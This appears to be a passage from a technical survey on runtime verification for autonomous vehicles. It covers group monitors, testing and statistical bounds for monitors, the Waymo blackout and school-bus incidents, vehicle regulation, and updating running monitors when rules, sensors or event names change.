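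*Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (2023) assumes that the network never loses or alters a message. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) numbers each component's messages, so a monitor that receives messages 7 and 9 can detect that 8 is missing. Numbering alone doesn't reveal that a car has permanently stopped sending messages, so cars should also send a status message at regular intervals. The 2019 method also assumes that no component joins or leaves during the run, but cars constantly arrive at and leave a crossing.

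### Rules that compare traces

Merging traces works when the question is what several cars did at the same time. A *hyperproperty* compares separate traces, which may come from different hours or days. Suppose two cars from the same fleet reach a traffic light that has lost power, one at noon and the other at five o'clock, in similar traffic. The first waits 10 seconds and the second waits 4 minutes. Both cars stop and then cross safely, so each trace passes the local rules. A fleet operator could add the rule that comparable waits differ by at most a minute:

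for all traces π and π′: similar(π, π′) → |wait(π) − wait(π′)| ≤ 60 s

Together the two traces violate this rule, which suggests that something changed between noon and five.

Such rules take more computation to monitor because the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of traces. A thousand traces form 499,500 pairs, and a rule that compares three traces at a time requires checking about 166 million combinations. The monitor may also have to keep old traces, since one recorded tomorrow could conflict with one from today. It can check some rules without keeping every trace. For example, if the operator sorts the waits into fixed categories, the monitor only has to store the shortest and longest wait in each.

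Other hyperproperties are hard to decide while traces are still coming in. One example is "for every car that gets stuck at a junction, another car gets through in similar conditions". If no other car has got through yet, a later trace might still show one that does. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024) studies both a single monitor that reads all the traces and separate monitors that communicate.

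### Securing a group property through local restrictions

A group monitor reports a deadlock only after it has formed. Researchers at the University of Oldenburg want to restrict each car's actions beforehand, so that the traffic as a whole keeps the required property. They use Multi-Lane Spatial Logic (MLSL), a formal language for the positions of cars on a motorway. Hilscher, Linker and colleagues introduced it in 2011 and proved that a lane-change controller prevents collisions among any number of cars. One version of the controller needs the exact amount of space each neighbouring car requires for safety, while another needs only the cars' sizes.

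In MLSL, a car *reserves* the stretch of lane it occupies, including its braking distance. It can also *claim* space in the next lane, which is like setting a turn signal. While it changes lanes, it holds reservations in both. *Synthesising Monitors for Autonomous Traffic*, a 2019 research plan by Bischopink, adds time limits to the logic. Its example rule requires every car that claims a lane to hold two reservations within t seconds, so a car can't signal indefinitely without changing lanes. The monitor for this rule starts a clock at the claim and reports a violation if the clock reaches t before the car holds both reservations.

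Before a car acts, its controller uses the monitors to check whether the action would break any car's rules. Ten cars with three rules each would run 300 monitors if every car monitored all 30 rules, but they wouldn't have to communicate. If each car monitored only its own rules, 30 monitors would be enough, but a car would have to request permission from the others before acting.

Bischopink (2023), in *Enforcing Timing Properties in Motorway Traffic*, works out a version with a central roadside unit:

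1. Each car uses its own rules to compute which sequences of traffic situations it could accept up to a time limit, and sends them to the unit.
2. The unit combines one sequence from each car and discards combinations that contradict themselves.
3. It checks whether the cars can produce the remaining combinations within their limits on speed and acceleration.
4. If it finds one that works, it tells each car which actions to take and when.

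Bischopink proves that any plan the unit finds satisfies every car's rules until the time limit, and that the unit finds such a plan whenever one exists. If none exists, the cars can still avoid a collision because each has reserved enough space to stop.

The proof assumes that all the cars can communicate, have data on each other's sizes and braking distances, and carry out the actions they receive. It also assumes a motorway with traffic in one direction and ignores friction in the equations of motion. A single human driver without a radio link would break the assumption about communication. The method could also require a lot of computation. If ten cars each send five sequences, there are almost 10 million combinations to check, although several processors can share the work. Bischopink had not yet implemented the method and left open whether it is fast enough for real traffic.

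Local restrictions also can't secure a property that the rules make impossible. If the four cars at the crossing must all yield to the right and also enter within 30 seconds, no joint plan exists. Someone has to change a rule, for example by letting a randomly chosen car go first. Schwammberger (2018) describes a related problem in *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL*. She confirmed with a verification tool that the original MLSL lane-change protocol was safe, but found that its controller was not live. She then extended the controller and verified that the new version was live.

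### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

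Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First signal outages detected, with no notable problems for the cars |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests rise far above the usual volume and answers take longer |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, though Waymo says some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

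A summary of a city hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to be the number of stops, not cars. According to the summary, people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases, and Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

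Waiting for confirmation is a sensible rule for one car, but it caused trouble when hundreds of cars shared the same pool of assistants. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called it an "operational management failure" and saw no apparent software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025).

If the assistants can answer 10 requests a minute and 15 arrive, the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach an assistant. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stationary robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the jam could require freeing particular cars first. He suggests that this may be difficult for an operator that treats each car as independent.

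A group monitor could have counted unanswered requests. In the example, an alarm set at 20 requests would go off after 4 minutes. A timer in each car that allowed a two-minute wait would go off only after about 6 minutes, and it wouldn't show that the cars had a common problem. On the actual day, an alarm at 5 pm would have come almost an hour before Waymo suspended service. A monitor that counted dark traffic lights could have raised an alarm at noon, but the cars handled them for about five hours after that, so the staff might have dismissed it as false. An alarm would have helped only if Waymo had a response ready, such as adding assistants or keeping cars out of the area.

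Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

A shared fault, rather than emergent behaviour, can make many cars stop at once. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure", but the investigation was still under way when Reuters (2026) reported the incident. If one shared fault disabled all the cars, a local monitor in each could have caught it with a rule against stopping in a traffic lane. A count of stationary cars would have detected both incidents without distinguishing their causes.

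### Patterns that nobody measures

A group monitor detects only the patterns its measure captures. On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in traffic afterwards, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo had introduced its blackout alert at least five months earlier, but that alert counts requests about dead traffic lights, which a jam of cars with empty batteries may not produce.

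In a later letter to the state, the mayor cited reports that the manual overrides meant for public safety workers had not worked as designed that night (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic*, 2026). A count of stationary cars in each district would have detected the stoppages during both the blackout and the fireworks. It would not detect a fleet that kept moving but sent hundreds of cars down the same residential street.

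## Testing a monitor before and after release

When a car with a monitor still breaks a rule, the fault may be in the formula, the code, the observations or the response, and engineers need different evidence for each.

| Question | Example of a failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formula express the rule? | A car satisfies the red-light formula by stopping 5.5 metres past the line | Legal review |
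| Does the code implement the formula? | A deadline counter starts at 4 instead of 3 | Proof, or comparison with a second generator |
| Are the observations accurate? | The camera software assigns the next lane's green light to the car | Sensor tests against independent measurements |
| Does the response keep the system safe? | The car brakes hard in front of a truck | Closed-loop trials, in which the surroundings react to the car |

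For the legal review, lawyers need the rules in a form they can read. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes how McLachlan and colleagues translate the legal text into structured English, then into Boolean logic, and draw the result as a "Lawmap" that shows how the requirements connect. Legal experts can then check whether the rules match the intent of the law and whether the thresholds that engineers added are defensible.

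Testing only the complete car can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose the distance sensor reads half a metre too short, and the braking calculation underestimates the stopping distance by half a metre. The car stops exactly at the line in every trial. If the supplier then corrects the sensor, the car will stop half a metre past the line.

### What to measure

Suppose engineers test a red-light monitor for 400 hours, and the drives contain 40 violations that they caused on purpose.

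| Measure | Definition | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of violations for which the monitor raised an alarm | 36 of 40, or 90% |
| False alarms | Alarms without an actual or imminent violation, per hour or kilometre | 12 in 400 hours, or 0.03 per hour |
| Warning time | Time from the alarm to the moment the violation would occur | At least 1.5 s for 30 of the 40 |
| Processing delay | Time from the sensor measurement to the alarm | 65 ms at worst |
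| Lost task performance | How much worse the system does its job with the monitor switched on | Trips take 2% longer |

A car at 14 m/s that brakes at 7 m/s² needs a warning 1.5 seconds before the line. The monitor gave that much warning for only 30 of the 40 violations, so the rate of useful detections is 75%, not 90%. An average warning time can hide this problem because a few very early alarms offset many late ones.

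A rate of 0.03 false alarms per hour means one every 33 hours for a single car, but 900 a day for a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day. Real violations are also much rarer on the road than in this test, so most alarms on the road could be false, as in the base-rate calculation for anomaly detectors.

All these results depend on the alarm threshold, so engineers should report them for several thresholds. REDriver's gains, for example, shrank sharply when its threshold rose from 0.9 to 1.0. Engineers also need a record of events that does not come from the monitor's own sensors, since a log built from the camera software's output would repeat that software's mistakes.

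### Why replay can't test an intervention

Engineers can test alarms cheaply by feeding the monitor sensor data from recorded drives and comparing its alarms with what happened. This gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate and a processing delay. But after the point where the monitor would have changed the drive, the recording no longer shows what would have happened.

Suppose a recording shows a car travelling at 14 m/s, with another car 10 metres behind it at the same speed. During the replay, the monitor triggers braking at 3 m/s². After 2 seconds the car would be 6 metres behind its recorded position, but the camera images would still show the view from the recorded position. If engineers recomputed the car's position but left the other traffic as recorded, the following car would hit it after about 2.6 seconds, although a real driver would probably have braked.

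Replay can also hide a collision. A pedestrian who waited at the kerb because the car kept its speed might have stepped out if the car had slowed down.

Testing the response therefore requires a closed loop. Some simulations close only part of the loop; Guan and Li's junction replay, for example, kept the side vehicle on its recorded path. A simulator with reactive traffic avoids this, but its results depend on how realistically the simulated drivers behave, so engineers should repeat some trials on a test track.

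Developers can also test the monitor in *shadow mode*, in which it runs in real cars and logs what it would have done, but has no control. This produces realistic false-alarm counts. Like replay, it doesn't show what the interventions would have led to.

### A test plan

The table shows a plan for the rule "the car stays stopped until the school bus withdraws its stop sign".

| Test | Example | Correct result |
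|---|---|---|
| Seeded fault | Engineers make the planner drive off while the sign is still out | An alarm early enough to keep the car stopped |
| Generated violation | A program varies the traffic and the bus's position until the car breaks the rule | An alarm in every run that contains a violation |
| Degraded sensor | Rain on the lens, a truck in front of the sign, data that arrive half a second late | An alarm or "unknown" if the sign is out, never "no violation" |
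| Unseen condition | A bus model and a city that the developers never used | About the same detection rate as for familiar buses |
| Lawful driving | The car passes a parked bus with its lights off | No alarm |

Engineers can seed faults in the monitor as well as in the car. They might change a "less than" to "greater than" in the code, or let a deadline run one sample too long. If every test still passes, the tests would miss a real mistake of that kind.

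To generate violations, a search program runs a scenario, computes its robustness, and changes details such as the timing of a light or the speed of another car. It keeps the changes that lower the robustness and repeats until the value falls below zero. But if the formula is wrong, the search can misclassify runs. With the original red-light formula, it would never count a car that stopped 5.5 metres past the line as a violation. Testers therefore need a separate check, such as the car's final position, to identify which runs broke the law.

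Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that use language models to help write scenarios. TARGET translates traffic regulations into a compact formal language, checks the result and builds simulator scenarios from it. SAFE starts from accident reports, including road sketches, and reconstructs the crash so that engineers can vary it. In both, the language model writes a structured description rather than the simulator script, so software can check the description first.

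Zheng and colleagues also recommend judging whether a set of tests is sufficient by checking that it covers the relevant objects and interactions, the known hazards, and situations close to a safety limit. For the fallback controller that must take over 23.2 metres before a red light, this means running many tests between 22 and 25 metres from the light and few at 80 metres. A common measure for neural networks is the share of neurons that the tests activate, but earlier studies found that raising this share doesn't necessarily uncover more faults.

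Engineers can use each set of unseen conditions for only one test. After they have studied the failures in the new city and corrected the monitor, they need another city for the next test.

### What 300 tests without a miss prove

Suppose a monitor catches all of 300 independent seeded violations. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a monitor catches the violation in all 300 tests, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%, because a monitor that misses 1% of violations would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). For n tests without a miss, the upper bound is approximately 3/n.

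| Tests | Misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The same approximation works for false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, engineers need about 3,000 hours without any.

The bound applies only to the kind of violation that the engineers seeded. Testing a monitor on 300 cars running red lights provides no evidence about whether it detects violations involving school buses, and little evidence about whether it detects cars running red lights at night if all 300 tests were in daylight.

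The tests also have to be independent. If engineers run 30 scenarios ten times each, and each scenario gives the same result every time, they have only 30 independent tests and a bound of 9.5%. Scenarios from a search program are useful for finding faults, but they are not a random sample of the violations that happen on the road, so the bound doesn't apply to real traffic. The bound also doesn't hold if the engineers correct the monitor after a miss and then repeat the same 300 tests.

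Testing for more kinds of violation requires more tests of each kind. If a monitor passes 300 tests without a miss for each of 20 kinds, engineers can have 95% confidence in each bound on the miss rate, but the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 64%. For 95% confidence in all 20 bounds together, they need about 600 tests without a miss for each kind.

### Proved properties and calibrated thresholds

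Test results of this kind are not proofs, a distinction central to the assurance agenda that Zheng and colleagues published in October 2026. They divide the work into three parts, each of which supplies something to a Simplex layer that runs in the car. They don't try to prove that the general-purpose model inside a car or robot is correct.

| Part | Work | What the Simplex layer receives |
|---|---|---|
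| Architecture | Convert the networks' output into explicit objects, relations and uncertainties | Observations that a monitor can read |
| Testing | Find failures and measure where they begin | Known failure modes and calibrated thresholds |
| Verification | Prove properties of the parts that are simple enough to analyse | Monitor logic and safety constraints |

Testing and verification also inform each other. A proof relies on assumptions, and engineers can test the situations where those assumptions might fail. A failed test may reveal that an assumption was wrong and the proof needs revision.

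Engineers have to find some thresholds by testing because they don't follow from any formal specification. One example is how uncertain the perception system may be before the fallback controller takes over. Zheng and colleagues insist that a threshold calibrated by testing still rests on empirical evidence, even when it is part of a monitor whose logic they have proved correct.

The braking condition from the section on responses relies on both kinds of evidence. Engineers can prove that the car will stop before the line if it switches to the fallback in time and its brakes deliver at least 7 m/s², a figure that comes from brake tests. In rain the brakes may deliver less than that, in which case the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees that the car will stop before the line.

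The agenda is a proposal, and its architecture is the hardest part to implement. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise and unfamiliar scenes will cause errors in the explicit description of the surroundings. Engineers using an end-to-end network would first have to add such a description and then show that it is accurate.

### Waymo and the school buses

The school-bus violations show how a fault can get past the tests before release and what it takes to confirm a fix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the behaviour to a software release dated August 20, 2025. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes treated a Waymo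 car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and made the car drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | First event that Waymo later linked to this behaviour; on the same day, a Waymo car drives around a school bus in Atlanta |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to release a correction outside its normal schedule |
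| November 5–17 | Waymo installs the correction in all affected cars |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall report |
| January 12, 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin after a remote assistant gives a wrong answer |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the correction worked |

Waymo found the September 22 violation through "field monitoring". The term could refer to software, staff or both, so it doesn't show which monitors run in the cars. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media. Its investigators reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before, given the fleet's mileage.

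The third source was the Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras that film passing cars. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, and the district reviewed the videos only after the news from Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found 19 violations between August 19 and November 14 (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). On November 24, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had corrected the fault and planned a recall.

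The correction changed the priority between two rules, so that staying stopped for a school bus now ranks above getting out of another vehicle's way. The recall required no further work on the cars because Waymo had finished installing the software update more than three weeks earlier.

Waymo's explanation may not account for every violation. Atlanta's schools had recorded violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), but the faulty release dates from August. In early December, Waymo tested two cars with seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours in Austin. *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* (School Transportation News) reports that the district recorded another two or three violations afterwards. Even if each car had met a bus every two minutes and made no mistakes, the resulting 240 encounters couldn't have ruled out a failure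 rate of 1%.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The wrong answer came from a person, so a test of the driving software alone would not have found this fault. Closed-loop trials of such a system have to include the remote assistants.

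NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the update, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Violations therefore continued, but the update may still have made them less frequent, because the period after it was nearly a year long, while less than three months separated the August release from the completed update. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, but NHTSA treats even the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

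Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it. By early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a result.

### What vehicle rules require

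No US federal agency approves an automated driving system before release. States write the traffic laws, and NHTSA can act when a vehicle's behaviour amounts to a safety defect. A manufacturer that finds such a defect must report it and provide a remedy, so Waymo had to file a recall report for a software update.

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 also requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school on January 23, 2026, the company informed NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. But because the order covers only crashes, it doesn't require companies to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, its file listed one incident reported by the media and none reported by the manufacturer.

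States also have powers over driverless cars. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a car breaks a traffic law. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that the state barred Waymo from its freeways in November, a few days before the company issued two recalls, over closed lanes and police hand signals.

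European rules address traffic law more directly. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires a fully automated driving system to obey the traffic rules of the country where it operates. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, also requires compliance with local traffic rules. The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to report safety-relevant occurrences after release.

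Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as travelling legally if the risk that it will commit a traffic infraction is "acceptably low". To meet that standard, a manufacturer needs an estimate of how often the whole car breaks the law, even if it has a proof about its monitor's code. Regulators have to decide how low that figure must be. The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform on the road.

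## Replacing a monitor while the system keeps running

A monitor that was correct at release can become wrong even if the intended rule stays the same. For example, it may check against the old speed limit after a city lowers it, or wait for an event that never arrives because a supplier renamed the signal. The table lists common changes and the part of the monitor that engineers have to edit for each.

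| Change | Example | What to edit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | A street's limit falls from 50 to 30 km/h | A parameter |
| Place of operation | The car moves to New York City, which generally bans right turns on red | The formula |
| Sensor | A new lidar sits 40 cm further back on the roof | The distance predicate, and thresholds calibrated on the old sensor |
| Event name | An update renames the signal for a bus's stop arm | The name that the predicate looks for |
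| Software component | An end-to-end network replaces the perception module and outputs no list of objects | The predicate's code, which now needs its own detector |
| Computing budget | The monitor can read only five samples a second instead of ten | The code, and every time limit counted in samples |

In New York, for example, the repaired red-light rule no longer has an exception for right turns and becomes □¬(red ∧ cross). Most of these edits are small, but it is harder to install them in a monitor that is partway through a check.

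### What a restart forgets

The simplest way to install a new monitor is to stop the old one and start the new one from its initial state. Take the deadline monitor from the section on generating monitors, which gives a car 3 seconds to slow below 0.5 m/s and counts down the remaining samples. Suppose a software update arrives just after the 2-second sample. The rule stays the same. (Which version should judge an open obligation when the rule itself changes is a question for the next section.)

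| Time | Speed | Counter if the state is kept | Counter after a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 m/s | 3 | 3 |
| 1 s | 4 m/s | 2 | 2 |
| 2 s | 2 m/s | 1 | 1, then reset to 0 |
| 3 s | 1 m/s | violation | 0 |

By 3 seconds the car has rolled past the stop line, so the trigger no longer holds, the countdown does not begin again, and the restarted monitor never reports the violation. A car creeping forward at 0.6 m/s would still be inside the 2-metre zone at 3 seconds. The restarted monitor would then set a new deadline and raise the alarm at 6 seconds instead of 3.

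A restart can also cause false alarms. Suppose a rule requires a car to stand still for 3 seconds before it moves off. If the monitor restarts 2 seconds into the stop, the new monitor counts only the last second and reports a violation, even though the car waited the full 3 seconds.

Copying the state isn't always enough either. If the update also raises the sampling rate from one to ten samples a second, a copied counter of 1 means a tenth of a second, so the deadline expires at 2.1 seconds instead of 3. The new monitor needs a counter of 10. Storing the remaining time in seconds avoids this mistake.

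Another option is to replay the recent past through the new monitor. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) points out that this requires a saved copy of enough of the trace, and that the monitor may have to reprocess a lot of it. Neither drawback matters much for a 3-second deadline, but both matter more over longer periods. A car may have been waiting behind a school bus for several minutes, and a public authority's duty to notify someone can stay open for a month.

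### Altering the automaton in place

*Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to change the running monitor instead of replacing it. An engineer writes the requirement in structured English by choosing a sentence pattern from a catalogue, such as "if P has occurred, then in response S eventually holds" within a time limit. Each pattern comes with templates for a metric temporal logic formula and an automaton, so filling in the pattern's blanks produces both.

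Their example is a body sensor network, which watches a patient's vital signs. A central hub requests data in repeated cycles. The requirement is that after each request the thermometer replies within 2 seconds, and the pulse sensor within another 2. The automaton has five states:

- *closed*: no cycle is running
- *open*: a cycle is running and no reply is due
- *waiting 1*: the thermometer's reply is due
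- *waiting 2*: the pulse sensor's reply is due
- *error*: a reply came too late, or the cycle ended without it

The current state therefore holds everything the monitor knows about the current cycle. For each kind of change, the catalogue contains a rule for editing the automaton and, where necessary, for choosing the new current state:

| Change | What happens to the current state |
|---|---|
| New time limit | It stays, and the monitor resets its timers |
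| Different event | It stays |
| Extra reply at the end of the chain | It stays |
| One reply dropped | If the monitor was waiting for that reply, it now waits for the next one |
| Order no longer matters | The automaton splits into one per sensor, and each takes over its own share |

In the last case, suppose the old automaton was in *waiting 2*. The thermometer has already replied, so its new automaton starts in *open*, while the pulse sensor's starts in *waiting*.

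The edit must not happen while the monitor is in the middle of a step, so Carwehl and colleagues put it into the same queue as the observations. The monitor uses the old automaton for observations ahead of the edit and the new one for those behind it. Immediately after the edit, it checks whether the new automaton should take a transition, because a shortened time limit may already have passed. A person still decides which requirement has changed and how.

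Carwehl and colleagues tested the method on an Arduino Mega, a hobbyist's circuit board with a 16 MHz processor and 8 kilobytes of working memory. They timed three kinds of change, adding a reply, removing one and swapping an event, by making each 1,000 times and repeating the series ten times. They then made the same 3,000 changes by deleting the old automaton and building a new one. They report that editing took 1.01 milliseconds per change and rebuilding took 5.11, which makes their method over five times faster.

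The 4-millisecond difference would hardly matter in a car, which travels about 6 centimetres in that time at 14 m/s. Preserving the monitor's state is more valuable. In a second test, the network went through five changes in a row: it gained a glucose sensor, the limit rose from 2 to 3 seconds, the thermometer dropped out, the scheduler took over the requests from the hub, and the order of replies stopped mattering. A rebuilt monitor would have returned to *closed* each time and waited for the next cycle, leaving the current one unchecked. That gap is short for a thermometer, but it comes at a bad time, because doctors add sensors when a patient gets worse.

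The evidence for correctness is weaker than the evidence for speed. The automata classified all 180 test traces correctly, but the rules stayed fixed during those tests. Carwehl and colleagues had no reference verdicts for a rule that changes partway through a trace, so they could only demonstrate that case on the body sensor network. The catalogue covers four sentence patterns, and three of the five edits work only for chains of replies.

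### When the old state is enough

Carwehl and colleagues wrote their edits by hand for each kind of change. In September 2026, Hublet and colleagues asked more generally for which pairs of rules the old monitor's state contains enough information to continue under the new rule. They studied rules about the past and monitors that keep a separate piece of state for each part of the formula, as most practical tools do.

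Let [s] be the set of histories that a monitor cannot tell apart from the history s. The change is possible exactly when, for every s,

[s] under the old rule ⊆ [s] under the new rule.

In words, the new monitor must not depend on any distinction that the old one has discarded. Suppose a public registry must notify people within 30 days of an administrative action, and the law cuts this to 15. The old monitor has to track the time since the action up to day 30, so its record also shows whether 15 days have passed. A monitor with a shorter deadline can therefore always replace one that is otherwise the same.

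By the same reasoning, lengthening a time limit isn't guaranteed to work. Once day 15 has passed, a monitor for a 15-day limit may store only "too late", which doesn't distinguish day 16 from day 29. A tool that stores the date of the action could still make the change.

Some changes fail because the old monitor never recorded a fact that the new rule depends on. Suppose the new rule requires each notification to follow the previous one within 30 days. If no administrative action has occurred, the old monitor is in the same state whether the registry sent a notification 30 days ago or never sent one. If another day passes without a notification, only the first history breaks the new rule.

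The wording of the old formula can also affect which new rules a monitor can switch to. "A pedestrian has crossed, or a cyclist has crossed" means the same as "a pedestrian or a cyclist has crossed". But a monitor for the first version stores whether a pedestrian has crossed and whether a cyclist has, while a monitor for the second stores only whether either has. So only the first can switch to a rule about pedestrians alone.

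Hublet and colleagues give an algorithm that decides the question for any pair of rules in their logic, and they checked the definitions and the main reductions with the proof assistant Lean. The problem is PSPACE-complete without time limits and EXPSPACE-complete with time measured in whole steps. With real-valued time, the computation required in the worst case can grow faster than any tower of exponentials. But engineers can run the check on office computers before they send out the update, rather than on the car.

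If the answer is no, the new monitor can still start with no history and run beside the old one until it has recorded enough. This takes 3 seconds for a rule that looks back 3 seconds. Until then, the new monitor should return "unknown" wherever the missing history could affect the verdict.

### When events change their names

All of this assumes that the monitor still recognises the events it reads. Bernabei and Pugliese (2026), in *Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets*, consider what happens when an update changes those events' names. In their example, a monitor checks that a system encrypts every message before sending it. The encryption step appears in the trace as "Encryptor" until an update replaces the component, and then as "CryptoEngine".

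The rule is written as □(¬send U Encryptor), which taken literally forbids every send, because "not send" is false at the moment of sending and no encryption happens in that same step. The intended rule is that an encryption step comes before each send. A monitor for the intended rule would raise a false alarm for every message after the update, because "Encryptor" no longer appears in its input. It is worse if an update renames an event that a rule *forbids*, because the monitor then raises no alarm when the rule is broken.

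Their method compares the events immediately before and after each step. Suppose the old traces run "certify, Encryptor, send" and the new ones run "certify, CryptoEngine, send":

| Step | Event before | Event after |
|---|---|---|
| Encryptor (old traces) | certify | send |
| CryptoEngine (new traces) | certify | send |

The name CryptoEngine appeared when Encryptor disappeared, and both steps have the same neighbours, so CryptoEngine probably does Encryptor's old job. The monitor's rule then keeps its formula, with CryptoEngine replacing Encryptor.

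Updates can also replace one event with several, or several with one. If either of two new events can replace the old one, the new formula accepts either. If one event becomes a sequence, such as loading a key and then encrypting, the formula requires the new events in that order. If several old events merge into one, the monitor has to tell them apart by the events around them, which works only if the old events had no neighbouring events in common. Bernabei and Pugliese present these substitutions as heuristics that aren't valid for every formula.

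Similar neighbours are evidence of a match, but not proof. If the update had replaced encryption with compression, the traces would run "certify, Compressor, send" and the comparison would look just as good. An engineer who accepted that match would have a monitor that certifies unencrypted messages. The method assumes that the update preserved the purpose of the step, which is what the monitor is supposed to check.

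Neighbours can also match while the system as a whole behaves differently. One of Bernabei and Pugliese's abstract counterexamples translates into messages like this:

| | First kind of trace | Second kind of trace |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | confidential, check, log, encrypt | public, check, log, send openly |
| After the update | confidential, check, log, send openly | public, check, log, encrypt |

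Every event has the same immediate neighbours before and after, yet the new system sends confidential messages openly. Comparing two events on each side would expose the difference here. More steps in between would require a wider window, and no fixed width works for every case.

Bernabei and Pugliese have begun to implement the method but report no experiments yet. For a manufacturer's own software, a list of renamed events in the release notes is more reliable than inferring the changes. The method makes more sense for components whose suppliers don't provide such a list, and even then only to narrow down the candidates for a person to check. However the mapping is obtained, a monitor should report any unrecognised event name and any expected name that has stopped appearing.

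### Preparing, inferring and reprogramming

Engineers can avoid editing a running monitor if they know the possible configurations in advance. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes systems that choose the active monitor from a predefined set. A car could carry one monitor per country and switch at the border, starting the next country's monitor a few minutes early to avoid a cold start. But the number of monitors grows quickly. Supporting 20 countries, 3 sensor packages and 4 software versions would take 240 monitors, and none of them would cover a change that nobody foresaw.

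The car also has to know which configuration applies. Older or purely mechanical components may not report theirs. Köhl, Dubslaff and Hermanns (2024), in *Configuration Monitor Synthesis*, generate monitors that work it out from behaviour. Their example is an email program that can sign messages, encrypt them or do both:

| Observed so far | Configurations still possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Sign only, encrypt only, both |
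| Sign | Sign only, both |
| Sign, then encrypt | Both |
| Sign, then send | Sign only |

The last row becomes less certain if the network can lose an observation. The program may have encrypted the message even though the monitor never received the event, so "both" remains possible.

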